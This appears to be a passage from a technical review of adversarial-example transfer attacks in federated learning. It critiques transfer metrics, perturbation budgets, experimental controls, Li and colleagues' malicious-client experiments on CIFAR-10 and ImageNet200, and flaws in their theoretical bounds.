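In a personalised federation, each client has its own model, so there is no single global model to attack. *pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests attacks made on one client's model against another's. One client perturbs its own test images using its own model and sends them to a second client. The score is the second model's accuracy on the perturbed images (its adversarial accuracy), averaged over pairs of clients. Kim, Singh and colleagues used the same measure in their 2023 comparison of insiders and outsiders.

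This measure counts an example that failed to fool the attacker's own model as evidence that the victim is robust. It also lacks a proper baseline, because Kim and colleagues measured clean and adversarial accuracy on different clients' images. A better baseline would be the victim's accuracy on the attacker's clean images. If that accuracy is 35% before the attack and 33% after it, the attack had almost no effect.

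Xiong and colleagues measure transfer by comparing losses. For an adversarial example $x'$, an attacker with weights $w_A$ and a victim with weights $w_V$, they take

$$\big|\,\ell(f(w_A; x'), y) - \ell(f(w_V; x'), y)\,\big|,$$

and a smaller gap means stronger transfer. The gap is convenient for theory, and they use it to prove a bound based on how far the two clients' data differ. As a test score it can be badly misleading.

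Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that this probability is below 10%, so another class must have a higher one and the model must be wrong. A loss below 0.69 means that the probability is above 50%, so the model must be right. The losses below are invented, but each case could occur.

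| Attacker's loss | Victim's loss | Gap | Which models are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Attacker's only |
| 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Both |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Both |

Judged by the loss gap alone, the example that fools neither model transfers best, and the one that fails on the victim ranks above both successful ones. Xiong and colleagues assume that the attacker's examples fool its own model, which excludes the first case but not the second. They plot the loss gap against the difference in data, but they plot attack success rates against the distance between the models' weights. When they report a "positive" relation between transferability and differences in data, they mean that the gap grows with those differences, so attacks transfer less well.

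*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) defines transfer by the loss an example causes on the target model. This ranks the four cases sensibly, since the two successful attacks cause the highest losses on the target. An average loss can still mislead, because a few very confident errors can outweigh many correctly classified images. Ten images with an average loss of 3 could include ten errors or only three.

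### Comparing perturbation budgets

All of these scores depend on how much the attacker may change the image. Xiong and colleagues use the same CIFAR-10 budget as Li and colleagues but take 100 steps instead of ten. The largest change this budget allows has a Euclidean length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Kim and colleagues' limit of 4.5 is about two and a half times as large if they measured it on the same pixel scale. However, image-processing code often subtracts each colour's average and divides by its standard deviation, which is commonly set to about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. If the limit applies after this step, 4.5 corresponds to about 0.9 on the original scale.

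| CIFAR-10 attack | Greatest length, with pixels from 0 to 1 | Change if all values move equally |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues | 1.74 | 8 levels of 255 |
| Kim and colleagues, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | 4.5 | About 21 levels |
| Kim and colleagues, if they divided by 0.2 | 0.9 | About 4 levels |

Their budget could therefore be larger or smaller than the usual one. Neither the paper nor the description of the group's code, *pFedDef v1* (Kim, 2022), states the scaling, and the description explains the setting only as the magnitude of the projection. The code's data handling comes from an earlier project, FedEM, so anyone who wants to compare the results should check the scaling there first.

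Even on the same scale, the two kinds of limit allow different changes. A length of 1.74 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, which a limit of 8/255 per value forbids. Kim and colleagues' attack can't change a pixel that much, because it moves each value by 0.01 per step for ten steps, or at most 0.1 in total. The effect of a length limit also depends on image size. They apply the same limit of 4.5 to colour photographs of celebrities at 50 × 50 pixels, where spreading it evenly gives each value about 13 levels instead of 21 (again with pixels from 0 to 1).

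In the group's follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models to resist perturbations of length 4.5 but attacked them with a limit of 4, reasoning that real attackers must avoid notice. A model that does well in this test may do worse against perturbations of the full length used in training. For news articles, they limited the attack to a length of 0.1 in the list of numbers that represents the text, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of changed words.

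An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by setting the perturbation budget on the original pixel scale, stating the type of limit, and testing several budget sizes.

### Controls

A transfer score means little without a baseline. When comparing two ways of training the target, the models should have the same clean accuracy. Li and colleagues stopped training their centralised and federated models at matching clean accuracy, and this could reverse a ranking. For ResNet50 models trained to resist adversarial examples, white-box adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 after full training was 46.09% for the centralised model and 39.11% for the federated one. When training stopped at about 80% clean accuracy, it was 23.27% for the centralised model and 36.44% for the federated one.

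With full training, the centralised model reached 89.46% clean accuracy and the federated model reached 81.05%. Stopping both near 80% to match their accuracy therefore compares a partly trained centralised model with a nearly finished federated one. Results at both matched accuracy and full training are more informative than either alone.

To find out whether taking part in training helped the attacker, the evaluator needs a comparison surrogate from a non-participant with similar data. Before dividing the dataset among the clients, the evaluator can set aside 5,000 images and later train a surrogate on them in the same way as for ten malicious clients with 500 images each. The important difference is that the global model was trained on the clients' images but not on the reserved ones. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison and also trained a surrogate on the related dataset CIFAR-100.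 Both surrogates were less effective than one trained on the clients' own data. Andreina and colleagues point out that most earlier transfer tests trained the surrogate on the target's entire training set, which no client in a federation has.

The evaluator should also train a surrogate with federated learning, because this strengthened Li and colleagues' attack. Splitting the malicious clients' pooled data at random worked about as well as keeping the original split. Some of the gain may come from the optimiser settings, because their centralised surrogates used momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, while the federated target used no momentum and a rate of 0.1. Andreina and colleagues argue that such choices can change a model's gradients, and hence how well attacks transfer. Training a centralised surrogate with the target's optimiser settings would help separate the effect of federated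 training from that of the optimiser.

An attacker can also tune its surrogate. In Andreina and colleagues' experiments, each participant chose its training settings through two rounds of up to 100 trials. An evaluator who trains one surrogate with default settings may be testing a weaker attacker than a real one.

Ten-step PGD is a weak basis for declaring a model safe. Kim and colleagues found that more steps lowered the accuracy of FedAvg and personalised models, but extra steps mainly fit the perturbation to the surrogate, which may not help against a very different target. Some attacks designed to transfer add momentum, so that each step continues partly in the previous direction, and others randomly transform the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on one exact input. Andreina and colleagues report that recent methods come close to 100% transfer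 on undefended models. Li and colleagues got stronger attacks than their default with either AutoAttack, which combines several attacks that need no manual tuning, or an attack that exploits the shortcut connections in networks such as ResNet50.

The whole test needs repeating with different random seeds. Li and colleagues report averages over four seeds for one experiment in an appendix. The standard deviations in Kim and colleagues' tables measure differences between clients within a federation, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The follow-up divides every dataset with the same seed, 12345.

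Results can differ substantially between setups that look alike. In *pFedDef*, CIFAR-10 models had a clean accuracy of 0.81 with FedAvg and 0.52 when each client trained alone. The 2023 version of the study gives 0.93 and 0.38. Changes in the settings may explain these shifts, which are larger than many of the differences between methods that tables of results are meant to show.

A reasonable design is to train three global models, each with its own division of the data, and draw ten sets of malicious clients for each. This requires 30 surrogates but only three full federated training runs. The evaluator should average the results for each global model and then compare the three averages, because ten surrogates tested on the same global model are not independent experiments.

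## How far a few clients' data take the attacker

Most of the evidence on attackers who have only their clients' data comes from one study. The preprint, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023), contained the main experiment. The final version, published in November 2024, added several controls and three more datasets.

In the main experiment, each of 100 clients has 500 random CIFAR-10 images, so all of them have about the same mix of classes. The two federated targets are a ResNet50, which stopped training at 90% clean accuracy, and a small convolutional network (CNN) from McMahan and colleagues' work, which stopped at 75%. Li and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients from 1 to 100 and trained each surrogate centrally. They ran everything on one RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, so an attacker wouldn't need much hardware.

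### From one client to a hundred

The table gives the transfer rate. A dash means that the study states no figure and shows the result only on a graph.

| Malicious clients | Images | ResNet50 | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.49% | – |
| 10 | 5,000 | 57.69% | – |
| 20 | 10,000 | About 90% | About 50% |
| 30 | 15,000 | 83.91% | – |
| 100 | 50,000 | 68.94% or 71.94% | 56.59% |

With one client's data, the attack practically fails, succeeding only 2.49% of the time. That may be no better than random noise of the same size, which might also change a few percent of the target's predictions, but the study didn't test this. With data from ten clients, the attack fools the ResNet50 more than half the time, and it does better with data from 20 clients than with data from all 100.

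The CNN is harder to fool. With data from twenty clients, the attacker's success rate is about 50%, close to the 56.59% achieved with a surrogate trained on all the data. A shortage of data explains only part of this resistance, because even a federated surrogate trained on every client's images reached 76.32%.

For a ResNet50 surrogate trained on all the data, the paper reports 68.94% in an appendix and 71.94% in the main text. The two values may come from separate training runs. If so, the result can vary by three points between runs, which is much less than the drop from about 90% at 20 clients.

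The general pattern also held on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet200 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

### Getting more out of the same images

A network trained from scratch on 500 images has too few examples to learn the task well, so Li and colleagues strengthened the ResNet50 surrogate with two standard techniques. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and they used AutoAugment, which transforms the training images to add variety, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. In a further test they replaced PGD with AutoAttack.

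| Malicious clients | Plain surrogate, PGD | Pretraining and AutoAugment, PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3% | 36% | – |
| 2 | About 3% | 48% | – |
| 3 | – | – | Over 80% |
| 5 | – | 70% | 81% |
| 7 | – | About 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 57.69% | Over 80% | 85% |

Li and colleagues base the main claim of their published abstract, a success rate of over 80% from 3% of the clients' data, on the AutoAttack results. The abstract calls this the "highest attack rate", although the paper reports 85% for AutoAttack with more clients. With PGD, the attacker needed about seven clients to reach 80%, even with both training techniques. An attack that exploits ResNet50's shortcut connections needed ten.

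The values for five and seven clients come from the preprint's introduction, and most of the others come from the body of the paper. These values are consistent if AutoAttack's success rate barely rises between three clients and five. One summary sentence in the paper conflicts with them because it gives a success rate above 40% for one or more clients, while the measured rate for one client is 36%.

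It is also unclear which surrogates AutoAttack used. They were probably trained with both techniques, because the preprint presents the AutoAttack results as a further improvement on the augmented surrogates. Otherwise, changing the attack alone would have had to raise the result for three clients' poor surrogate to over 80%, which seems unlikely.

A defender should plan for the stronger surrogates, since anyone can download pretrained weights. But pretraining may help less on other tasks. ImageNet has many photographs of dogs, ships and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. An attacker in a federation of hospitals may not find a public dataset that matches the hospitals' scans so closely.

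### Why more data can weaken the attack

Li and colleagues suggest that two effects shape the ResNet50 curve. A surrogate trained on few images is inaccurate, and its decision boundary is far from the target's. More data brings the boundaries closer until the surrogate is about as accurate as the target. After that, the main obstacle is that the surrogate was trained centrally, while the target was trained by averaging clients' weights.

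To test this, they divided the attacker's data among simulated clients and trained the surrogate with federated learning. This helped only slightly when few clients were malicious, but the transfer rate no longer fell as their number grew, and it reached 99% when all 100 were malicious. At that point the surrogate is nearly a second copy of the target, because it was trained on the same data by the same method. The outside attacker in Kim and colleagues' work, who also used a second federated model, was about as successful on CIFAR-10.

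A defender can therefore learn little about small groups of attackers from the 99% result. The result does show that the training method matters, but the explanation for the falling curve is incomplete. If the difference in training stayed the same as the attacker gained data, the curve should level off. Instead it drops by about 20 points, so the difference would have to grow with more data, and the study doesn't show that it does.

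Li and colleagues' comparison of models trained on all the data also complicates the explanation. The table gives the transfer rate for each surrogate-target pair.

| Dataset and network | Surrogate | Federated target | Centralised target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Federated | 99.83% | 97.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Centralised | 71.94% | 91.48% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | Federated | 76.32% | 71.84% |
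| CIFAR-10, CNN | Centralised | 56.59% | 68.19% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | Federated | 95.60% | 86.74% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | Centralised | 54.00% | 83.13% |

Federated surrogates beat centralised ones against centralised targets in all three cases, so a match in training method can't be the only factor. Federated training, or the optimiser settings that went with it, seems to produce surrogates whose adversarial examples transfer better to both kinds of target.

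Stopping training at 90% accuracy may also contribute to the fall. A centralised ResNet50 with all the training data can exceed 95%, so this rule cuts its training short. A surrogate with 10,000 images may never reach 90% and would then train to the end. If so, the curve mixes the effect of more data with that of shorter training. Giving every surrogate the same number of training steps and reporting its clean accuracy would help separate the two.

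### Whether the attacker must know who held which image

To train a federated surrogate, the attacker has to divide its images among simulated clients. Li and colleagues checked whether this division has to match the real one. They generated two random divisions of the training set, used one for the target and the other for the surrogate, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. The results did not differ significantly from those obtained with the same division for both (paired t-test, p = .393).

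A p-value that high doesn't prove that the two approaches are equally good, and four repetitions could miss a modest difference. Still, one would expect this result with these data, because both divisions are random and give the simulated clients about the same mix of classes. When clients' data are heterogeneous, the division determines which classes each client has, so an evaluator would need to run the test again.

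### Using the target's answers as labels

The comparison with query-based attacks is narrow. Li and colleagues explain in the preprint that the query-based attacker trained on the same clients' images and only replaced their true labels with the target's predictions. This probably left most labels unchanged, since a model with 90% accuracy on new images usually does even better on images it trained on. That would explain why the queries gave only a slight advantage over the surrogate trained on the true labels.

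Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who has no client data and must query the target with images from elsewhere, so an operator can't use their experiment to judge whether outsiders with many queries are more dangerous than clients with data.

When the surrogate was trained on the target's labels, the transfer rate kept rising beyond 20 clients instead of falling. The surrogate was still trained centrally, so the difference between central and federated training can't be the whole reason for the fall seen with the original labels.

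### Does taking part matter?

In a data-only attack, the surrogate depends entirely on the images, so a thief who copied ten clients' images without joining the federation could train the same surrogate. Taking part helps the attacker only because the target also trains on those images, which may lead both models to learn some of the same accidental patterns.

Li and colleagues' surrogates were less successful when trained on similar images from outside the federation, which fits this explanation. The outside images came in three versions: one with an even mix of classes, one with a mix drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, and one divided so that each simulated client had only about five classes. The even version is the fairest comparison because the malicious clients' data were also even. Worse results with the uneven versions could be due to their class mix alone.

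The evidence for an advantage is fairly weak. The study plots the advantage without stating its size or testing its significance, and it doesn't give the source of the outside images. If they came from the CIFAR-10 training set, the federation must have trained on fewer images than in the main experiment. The control also seems to use surrogates without pretrained weights. An outsider can download the same pretrained weights as a client, and using them might shrink the advantage.

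The surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 was also ineffective, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of taking part. CIFAR-100 has different classes, so its images differ from the clients' images in content as well as in whether the target trained on them. The score is also hard to interpret, because the transfer rate includes only images that the surrogate classifies correctly, and a network that outputs only CIFAR-100 classes has no correct label for a CIFAR-10 image. Li and colleagues must have adapted the surrogate or the score, but they don't describe how.

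A better test would keep the surrogate fixed and change the target. An evaluator could train one global model with the ten malicious clients, train another with ten new clients in their place, and attack both with examples from the same surrogate. Both targets would train on the same amount of data, but only one would train on the attacker's images. The difference in attack success, averaged over several pairs of targets and several groups of clients, would measure what the attacker gains by taking part.

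### Unknown architectures and partial participation

A client that never sees the model may not know its architecture. Li and colleagues tested this case by attacking ResNet50 with surrogates based on VGG16, an older design without shortcut connections, and attacking VGG16 with ResNet50 surrogates. In both cases the transfer rate followed a similar pattern as the number of malicious clients changed. Hiding the architecture does not prevent the attack, although they don't report how much less often it succeeds when the attacker guesses the wrong architecture.

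They also simulated malicious clients that take part in only some of the training by attacking at five stages, from 40 to 200 epochs, and again found a similar pattern. But attacking at an early stage is different from leaving early, because after a client leaves, the target continues to learn from everyone else without that client's influence.

To test directly whether the target model gradually loses the patterns it learned from the malicious clients' images, an evaluator could remove those clients halfway through training, say at round 200 of 400. If a tenth of the clients take part in each round, each malicious client would have trained about 20 times by then. After training ends, the evaluator could compare attacks on this model with attacks on one that kept the malicious clients throughout. If the patterns fade, attacks should transfer less well to the model that lost those clients.

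### Share of the data or number of images

Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment with federations of 10 and 30 clients. The image counts below assume that they again divided all 50,000 training images equally.

| Clients in the federation | Malicious clients | Share of the data | Images | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 5,000 | Over 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 5,000 | Over 70% |
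| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5,000 | 57.69% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 30 | 5 | 17% | About 8,300 | 90% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 10,000 | About 90% |

The amount of data seems to matter more than the number of clients that hold it. This is a concern for small federations of large organisations. If ten hospitals contribute equally, a single dishonest one has a tenth of the data, which was enough to fool the target more than half the time even with a plain surrogate.

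The results are harder to apply to large federations because the experiments always use the same 50,000 images. An attacker with a larger share of the data therefore also has more images, and either could cause the higher transfer rate. In a federation of a million phones with 500 images each, 20 clients would have 10,000 images but only 0.002% of the data.

If the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the data, an attacker would need tens of thousands of phones to hold even 3% of that federation's data. If it depends on the number of images instead, a few dozen phones could be enough, however large the federation. Pretraining raised one client's success from about 3% to 36% without changing its share, so much of its weakness came from a poor surrogate, which points toward the second possibility. The comparison with outside images points toward the first, because it suggests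 that an attacker benefits when the target has trained on the attacker's data, and twenty phones among a million would have almost no influence on the target.

To separate the effect of how much data the attacker holds from the effect of its share of the training data, an evaluator could give the attacker the same 5,000 images in every test and train targets on 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 images that include those 5,000. The attacker's share would fall from 50% to 10% while its surrogate stayed the same. Targets trained on less data would probably be less accurate, so the evaluator would have to stop training each one at the same clean accuracy. If the transfer rate hardly changed, a large federation would offer less protection than the percentages suggest.

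### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is by Xiong and colleagues, whose attacker has its own local model as well as data. They tested two architectures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with even and heterogeneous data, using four gradient-based attacks. Without a defence, the victims' accuracy on the adversarial examples was below 1% in every case.

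That is a different measure from the transfer rate, and some of the attacks were stronger than ten-step PGD. The gap from a data-only attack is still large, since a single client among 100 using PGD succeeded at most 36% of the time, even after pretraining and augmentation.

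## Which features of a federation raise or lower transfer

Li and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that a federated model resists adversarial examples better than a centralised model with the same clean accuracy. They attribute this to spreading the training data over many clients and averaging the clients' updates. If they are right, an operator could make attacks transfer less often just by changing how the federation trains.

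### Federated and centralised models of equal accuracy

Part of the evidence comes from white-box tests in which Li and colleagues compared models whose training was stopped at the same clean accuracy, and then compared fully trained models. The table gives adversarial accuracy in percent.

| Model | Centralised, matched | Federated, matched | Centralised, fully trained | Federated, fully trained |
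|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 1.24 | 3.68 | 0.35 | 3.98 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN, adversarially trained | 20.89 | 25.50 | 28.92 | 24.35 |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | 3.68 | 13.42 | 8.41 | 15.68 |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50, adversarially trained | 31.20 | 38.31 | 32.84 | 41.13 |

On CIFAR-10, the two matched ResNet50 models both misclassified almost every perturbed image. Out of 10,000 test images, the centralised model got one right and the federated model got five. After full training, the centralised model got 40 right and the federated model got two.

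The advantage is much clearer on ImageNet200. Of the images that each matched model classified correctly when clean, the attack fooled the federated model on about 76% and the centralised one on about 93%. The bottom row is the best evidence for the claim, because the fully trained models there have almost the same clean accuracy (54.92% federated, 55.59% centralised), so neither had to be stopped early to match the other. The federated model still leads by eight points. The optimiser settings differed, but step size alone probably doesn't explain the lead, because the centralised runs' momentum roughly made up for their lower learning rate.

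The ImageNet200 attack, though, had a small budget of 2/255. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial accuracy was zero for both kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for a federated model on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. Federated training may help only against small perturbations, but a test in which both models score zero can't show which is harder to fool.

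Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) got mixed results on a quite different kind of data, the electricity use of 19 Canadian households. In *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, they trained an LSTM (an older design for sequences) and a transformer to spot days of unusual use, then attacked both with white-box methods. The table gives the share of predictions each attack changed.

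| Network | Attack | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Fast gradient sign | 49.4% | 52.98% |
| LSTM | PGD | 86.8% | 78.55% |
| Transformer | Fast gradient sign | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| Transformer | PGD | 82.03% | 76.19% |

Telila and colleagues write that both attacks succeeded more often against the federated models, but their figures show this only for the one-step attack. PGD succeeded more often against the centralised models. Their description of PGD has no step that projects the input back inside a budget, so ten steps could move a value ten times as far as the one-step attack could. The federated models were also less accurate before any attack, by about four points for the LSTM and nearly ten for the transformer.

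Results for models trained on adversarial examples are also mixed. *FAT* (2020) reports lower adversarial accuracy for federated models than for centralised ones, with the largest drop, from 80.35% to 69.4%, on pictures of clothing. In *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023), a federation of five clients did slightly worse against PGD than centralised training, while a federation of ten did 5% better.

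### The advantage depends on the surrogate

A disguised client without the model's weights depends on transfer from a surrogate. In Li and colleagues' tests with surrogates trained on all the data, the federated target was harder to fool than the centralised target when the surrogate was centralised, but easier to fool when the surrogate was also federated.

This reversal occurred in all three of their comparisons. The table shows how the transfer rate against the federated target differed from the rate against the centralised target.

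| Dataset and network | With a centralised surrogate | With a federated surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 19.5 points lower | 2.2 points higher |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 11.6 points lower | 4.5 points higher |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | 29.1 points lower | 8.9 points higher |

Since the attacker chooses the surrogate, a fair comparison uses the best one available against each target. In these tests that was always the federated surrogate, and against it the federated model was the weaker of the two. Most of the federated model's apparent resistance came from a mismatch between how the surrogate and target were trained, which an attacker can remove by simulating a federation. The outside attacker in Kim and colleagues' study did this and fooled the CIFAR-10 target almost every time.

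These federated surrogates were trained on a whole federation's data. The earlier tests with small groups showed that an attacker with only a few clients' images gains little from federated training, so some resistance to such an attacker remains. But that resistance comes mostly from the attacker's shortage of data, which would probably protect a centralised model as well.

### More clients, more uneven data and wider averaging

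Li and colleagues next looked for the features of federated learning that lower transfer. They trained many federated targets, changing one setting at a time:

- the number of clients sharing the dataset
- the largest number of classes any client could hold
- the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$, where a smaller value means more heterogeneous data
- how unequal the clients' datasets were in size
- the number of clients averaged per round, from 1 to 100

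They attacked almost all of these targets with a centralised surrogate trained on the full dataset. For the averaging tests, they also used a surrogate trained on 30 clients' data, apparently also centrally. The results below could therefore reflect the same mismatch between surrogate and target as before. Training the target less like a centralised model would lower transfer from a centralised surrogate even if the target became no harder to fool in general.

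The table gives Spearman coefficients, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. They run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no tendency either way.

| Setting increased | ResNet50 | p | CNN | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients sharing the data | −0.63 | .003 | −0.83 | < .001 |
| Classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | < .001 | 0.45 | .009 |
| Classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | < .001 | 0.67 | .005 |
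| Dirichlet $\alpha$ | 0.59 | .006 | 0.07 | .76 |
| Inequality of dataset sizes | −0.44 | .05 | 0.05 | .84 |
| Clients averaged, full-data surrogate | −0.79 | < .001 | −0.83 | < .001 |
| Clients averaged, 30-client surrogate | −0.71 | < .001 | −0.77 | < .001 |

Transfer fell as more clients shared the data, as each client's data became less varied, and as the server averaged more clients per round. For the CNN, neither $\alpha$ nor the inequality of dataset sizes had a significant effect. (The main text gives weaker p-values for the number of clients, .03 and .01, but these would still count as significant.)

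The two null results don't rule out an effect. A coefficient of 0.59 with a p-value of .006 implies about 20 data points, and the CNN's figures fit the same number. With so few points, a measured coefficient of 0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.5. Still, the CNN did respond to the number of classes per client, so heterogeneity seems to matter for it mainly when some classes are missing altogether.

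A high coefficient also doesn't mean a large effect, because the coefficient depends only on the order of the results. In the plots of the averaging tests, no transfer rate for ResNet50 falls below 56%, even when the server averages all 100 clients, so the attack is still a serious problem for the operator.

Some settings also changed more than one thing at once. If the server kept selecting a tenth of the clients, it would have used only one client per round in a federation of ten, with nothing to average, but would have averaged ten in a federation of 100. Comparing the first two rows would then not separate the effect of the number of clients from the effect of averaging. Each client also does less work when more clients share the same 50,000 images. With five passes and batches of 50, a client takes 500 local steps when ten clients share the data and 50 when 100 do.

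Li and colleagues found that transfer still fell as more clients took part when they replaced the ordinary average with each of three rules designed to resist poisoning. The basic form of one of these rules, Krum, keeps a single client's update and discards the rest. If they used that form, the server averaged nothing in those tests, so averaging can't be the whole explanation for the trend.

Heterogeneous data also usually make the target model less accurate. A federation whose clients hold two classes each may never reach the 90% accuracy at which Li and colleagues stopped training. If theirs did not, the lower accuracy of the heterogeneous targets may explain part of the fall in transfer.

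Heterogeneity, or uneven data across clients, seems to make a model more vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. Zhang and colleagues combined five adversarial training methods with four federated algorithms and tested each pair on even and uneven data. Uneven data lowered both clean and adversarial accuracy for all 20 pairs. With FedAvg and ordinary PGD training, for example, clean accuracy fell from 57.99% to 46.84% and adversarial accuracy from 31.95% to 26.79%.

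Xiong and colleagues' results are better evidence of how much data heterogeneity protects against an insider with a local model. They write that attacks on undefended models are "slightly less effective" when data are heterogeneous, but adversarial accuracy is below 1% either way, so any difference is too small to protect anyone.

### A lower bound on gradient alignment

Li and colleagues offer two theorems to explain these trends. The first concerns $R$, the cosine that measures gradient alignment between surrogate and target. The surrogate is an ideal centralised model with weights $\theta_\star$, and the target is a federated model with weights $\theta'$. According to the theorem,

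$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; \frac{2\mu(\gamma+T-1)\,\lVert\theta_\star\rVert^2}{4(B+C)\kappa+\mu^2\gamma\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_\star\rVert^2},$$

$$B=\sum_k p_k^2\sigma_k^2+6L\Gamma+8(E-1)^2G^2,\qquad C=\frac{4E^2G^2}{K}.$$

$T$ is the total number of training steps, $K$ is the number of clients averaged per round, and $E$ is the number of local steps between averages. In the description of FedAvg, $E$ is instead the number of passes. $\Gamma$ measures heterogeneity, $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data, $\sigma_k$ describes the noise in its gradients, and $G$ limits their size. $L$ and $\mu$ are limits on how sharply the loss curves, $\kappa$ is $L/\mu$, $\gamma$ is the larger of $8\kappa$ and $E$, and $\theta_1$ is the model after one step.

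More heterogeneity or more local steps make $B$ larger, which lowers the bound. Li and colleagues set $E$ and $K$ to 1 for centralised training, which shrinks the $G^2$ terms from $8(E-1)^2G^2+4E^2G^2/K$ to $4G^2$. The bound is therefore higher for a centralised target whenever the federated clients take at least two local steps. They conclude that attacks from a centralised surrogate transfer less well to a federated model.

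That doesn't follow, because the true value can be well above its lower bound. Suppose the lower bound is 0.2 for the federated target and 0.4 for the centralised one. The true cosines could be 0.9 and 0.5, which would make the federated target easier to attack.

The bound also can't be right as it stands. A cosine is never greater than 1, but the bound grows in proportion to training time once $T$ is large, because $T$ appears only in the numerator. If the bound is 0.5 after a long run, it is about 1.5 after a run three times as long.

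The error enters in the proof. There Li and colleagues use a simple model in which $R$ equals the cosine between the two sets of weights, $\theta_\star^{\top}\theta'/(\lVert\theta_\star\rVert\lVert\theta'\rVert)$. To get rid of the lengths in the denominator, they claim that the gap between the federated model's loss and the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$\ell(\theta')-\ell(\theta_\star)=(\theta'-\theta_\star)^{\top}X^{\top}X(\theta'-\theta_\star)\;\ge\;\lVert\theta'\rVert\,\lVert\theta_\star\rVert,$$

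where $X$ holds the training data. When the two models coincide, the middle expression is zero, but the right-hand side is the squared length of the weights. The inequality also fails when the models are merely close. With one weight, a single input of 1, $\theta_\star=2$ and $\theta'=2.1$, the middle expression is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 4.2.

Training is supposed to bring $\theta'$ close to $\theta_\star$, so the inequality fails in the case the theorem describes. The proof then divides by the loss gap, which shrinks as training continues, so the bound grows without limit. Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy the inequality and would also minimize the loss used in the proof, $\theta^{\top}X^{\top}X\theta$, but a zero vector has no direction, so the cosine is undefined there.

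The theorem's lower bound also rises as the server averages more clients, because a larger $K$ makes $C$ smaller, whereas transfer fell in the experiments. In the ResNet50 setup, where each client takes 50 local steps, the two terms with $G^2$ add up to $29{,}208\,G^2$ for one client per round and $19{,}308\,G^2$ for 100, so going from one client to 100 would raise the bound by up to about half. A rising lower bound doesn't strictly contradict a falling cosine. But if a change in the bound needn't mean a change in transfer, the theorem can't support the findings on heterogeneity either, because that argument treats one as the other.

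### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

The second theorem is meant to explain the effect of averaging. Take $n$ models trained on independent datasets and let $f_n$ be the average of their outputs. For an adversarial example $x'$ with correct answer $y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f_n(x'))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar f(x'))^2\big]+\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f(x')-f(x'))^2\big],$$

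where $\bar f$ is the average over all the training sets that could have been drawn. The first term is the error that all such models share. The second comes from the accidents of each training set, and averaging shrinks it because independent accidents tend to cancel.

The formula is correct for independent models, but clients in FedAvg aren't independent. They start every round from the same global weights, and those weights already reflect what earlier clients learned. For correlated models, the second term becomes

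$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(f)+\frac{n-1}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(f,f'),$$

a result that *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) traces to Ueda and Nakano. If any two clients' outputs have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten clients leaves 91% of one model's variance and averaging 100 leaves 90.1%. With independent models the figures would be 10% and 1%. The theorem may therefore greatly overstate the gain from averaging more clients.

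FedAvg also averages weights instead of outputs, which can give very different results for a neural network, as McMahan and colleagues showed in their test with different random starts. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows that when the weights are close together, averaging them roughly matches averaging the outputs. The variance again falls with the number of models, but the error gains a covariance term and a term for the distance between the weights. The approximation needs models that are close together, and such models will usually be highly correlated, which limits the benefit of averaging them.

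Even with perfect independence, averaging would not reduce the first term. If transfer comes mainly from non-robust features that every network learns from the same kind of data, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest, much of the damage is in that shared term. The finding that transfer fell with wider averaging still stands, but it lacks a good theoretical explanation, so there is little reason to expect it to hold against a different surrogate.

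### A bound based on the clients' class mixes

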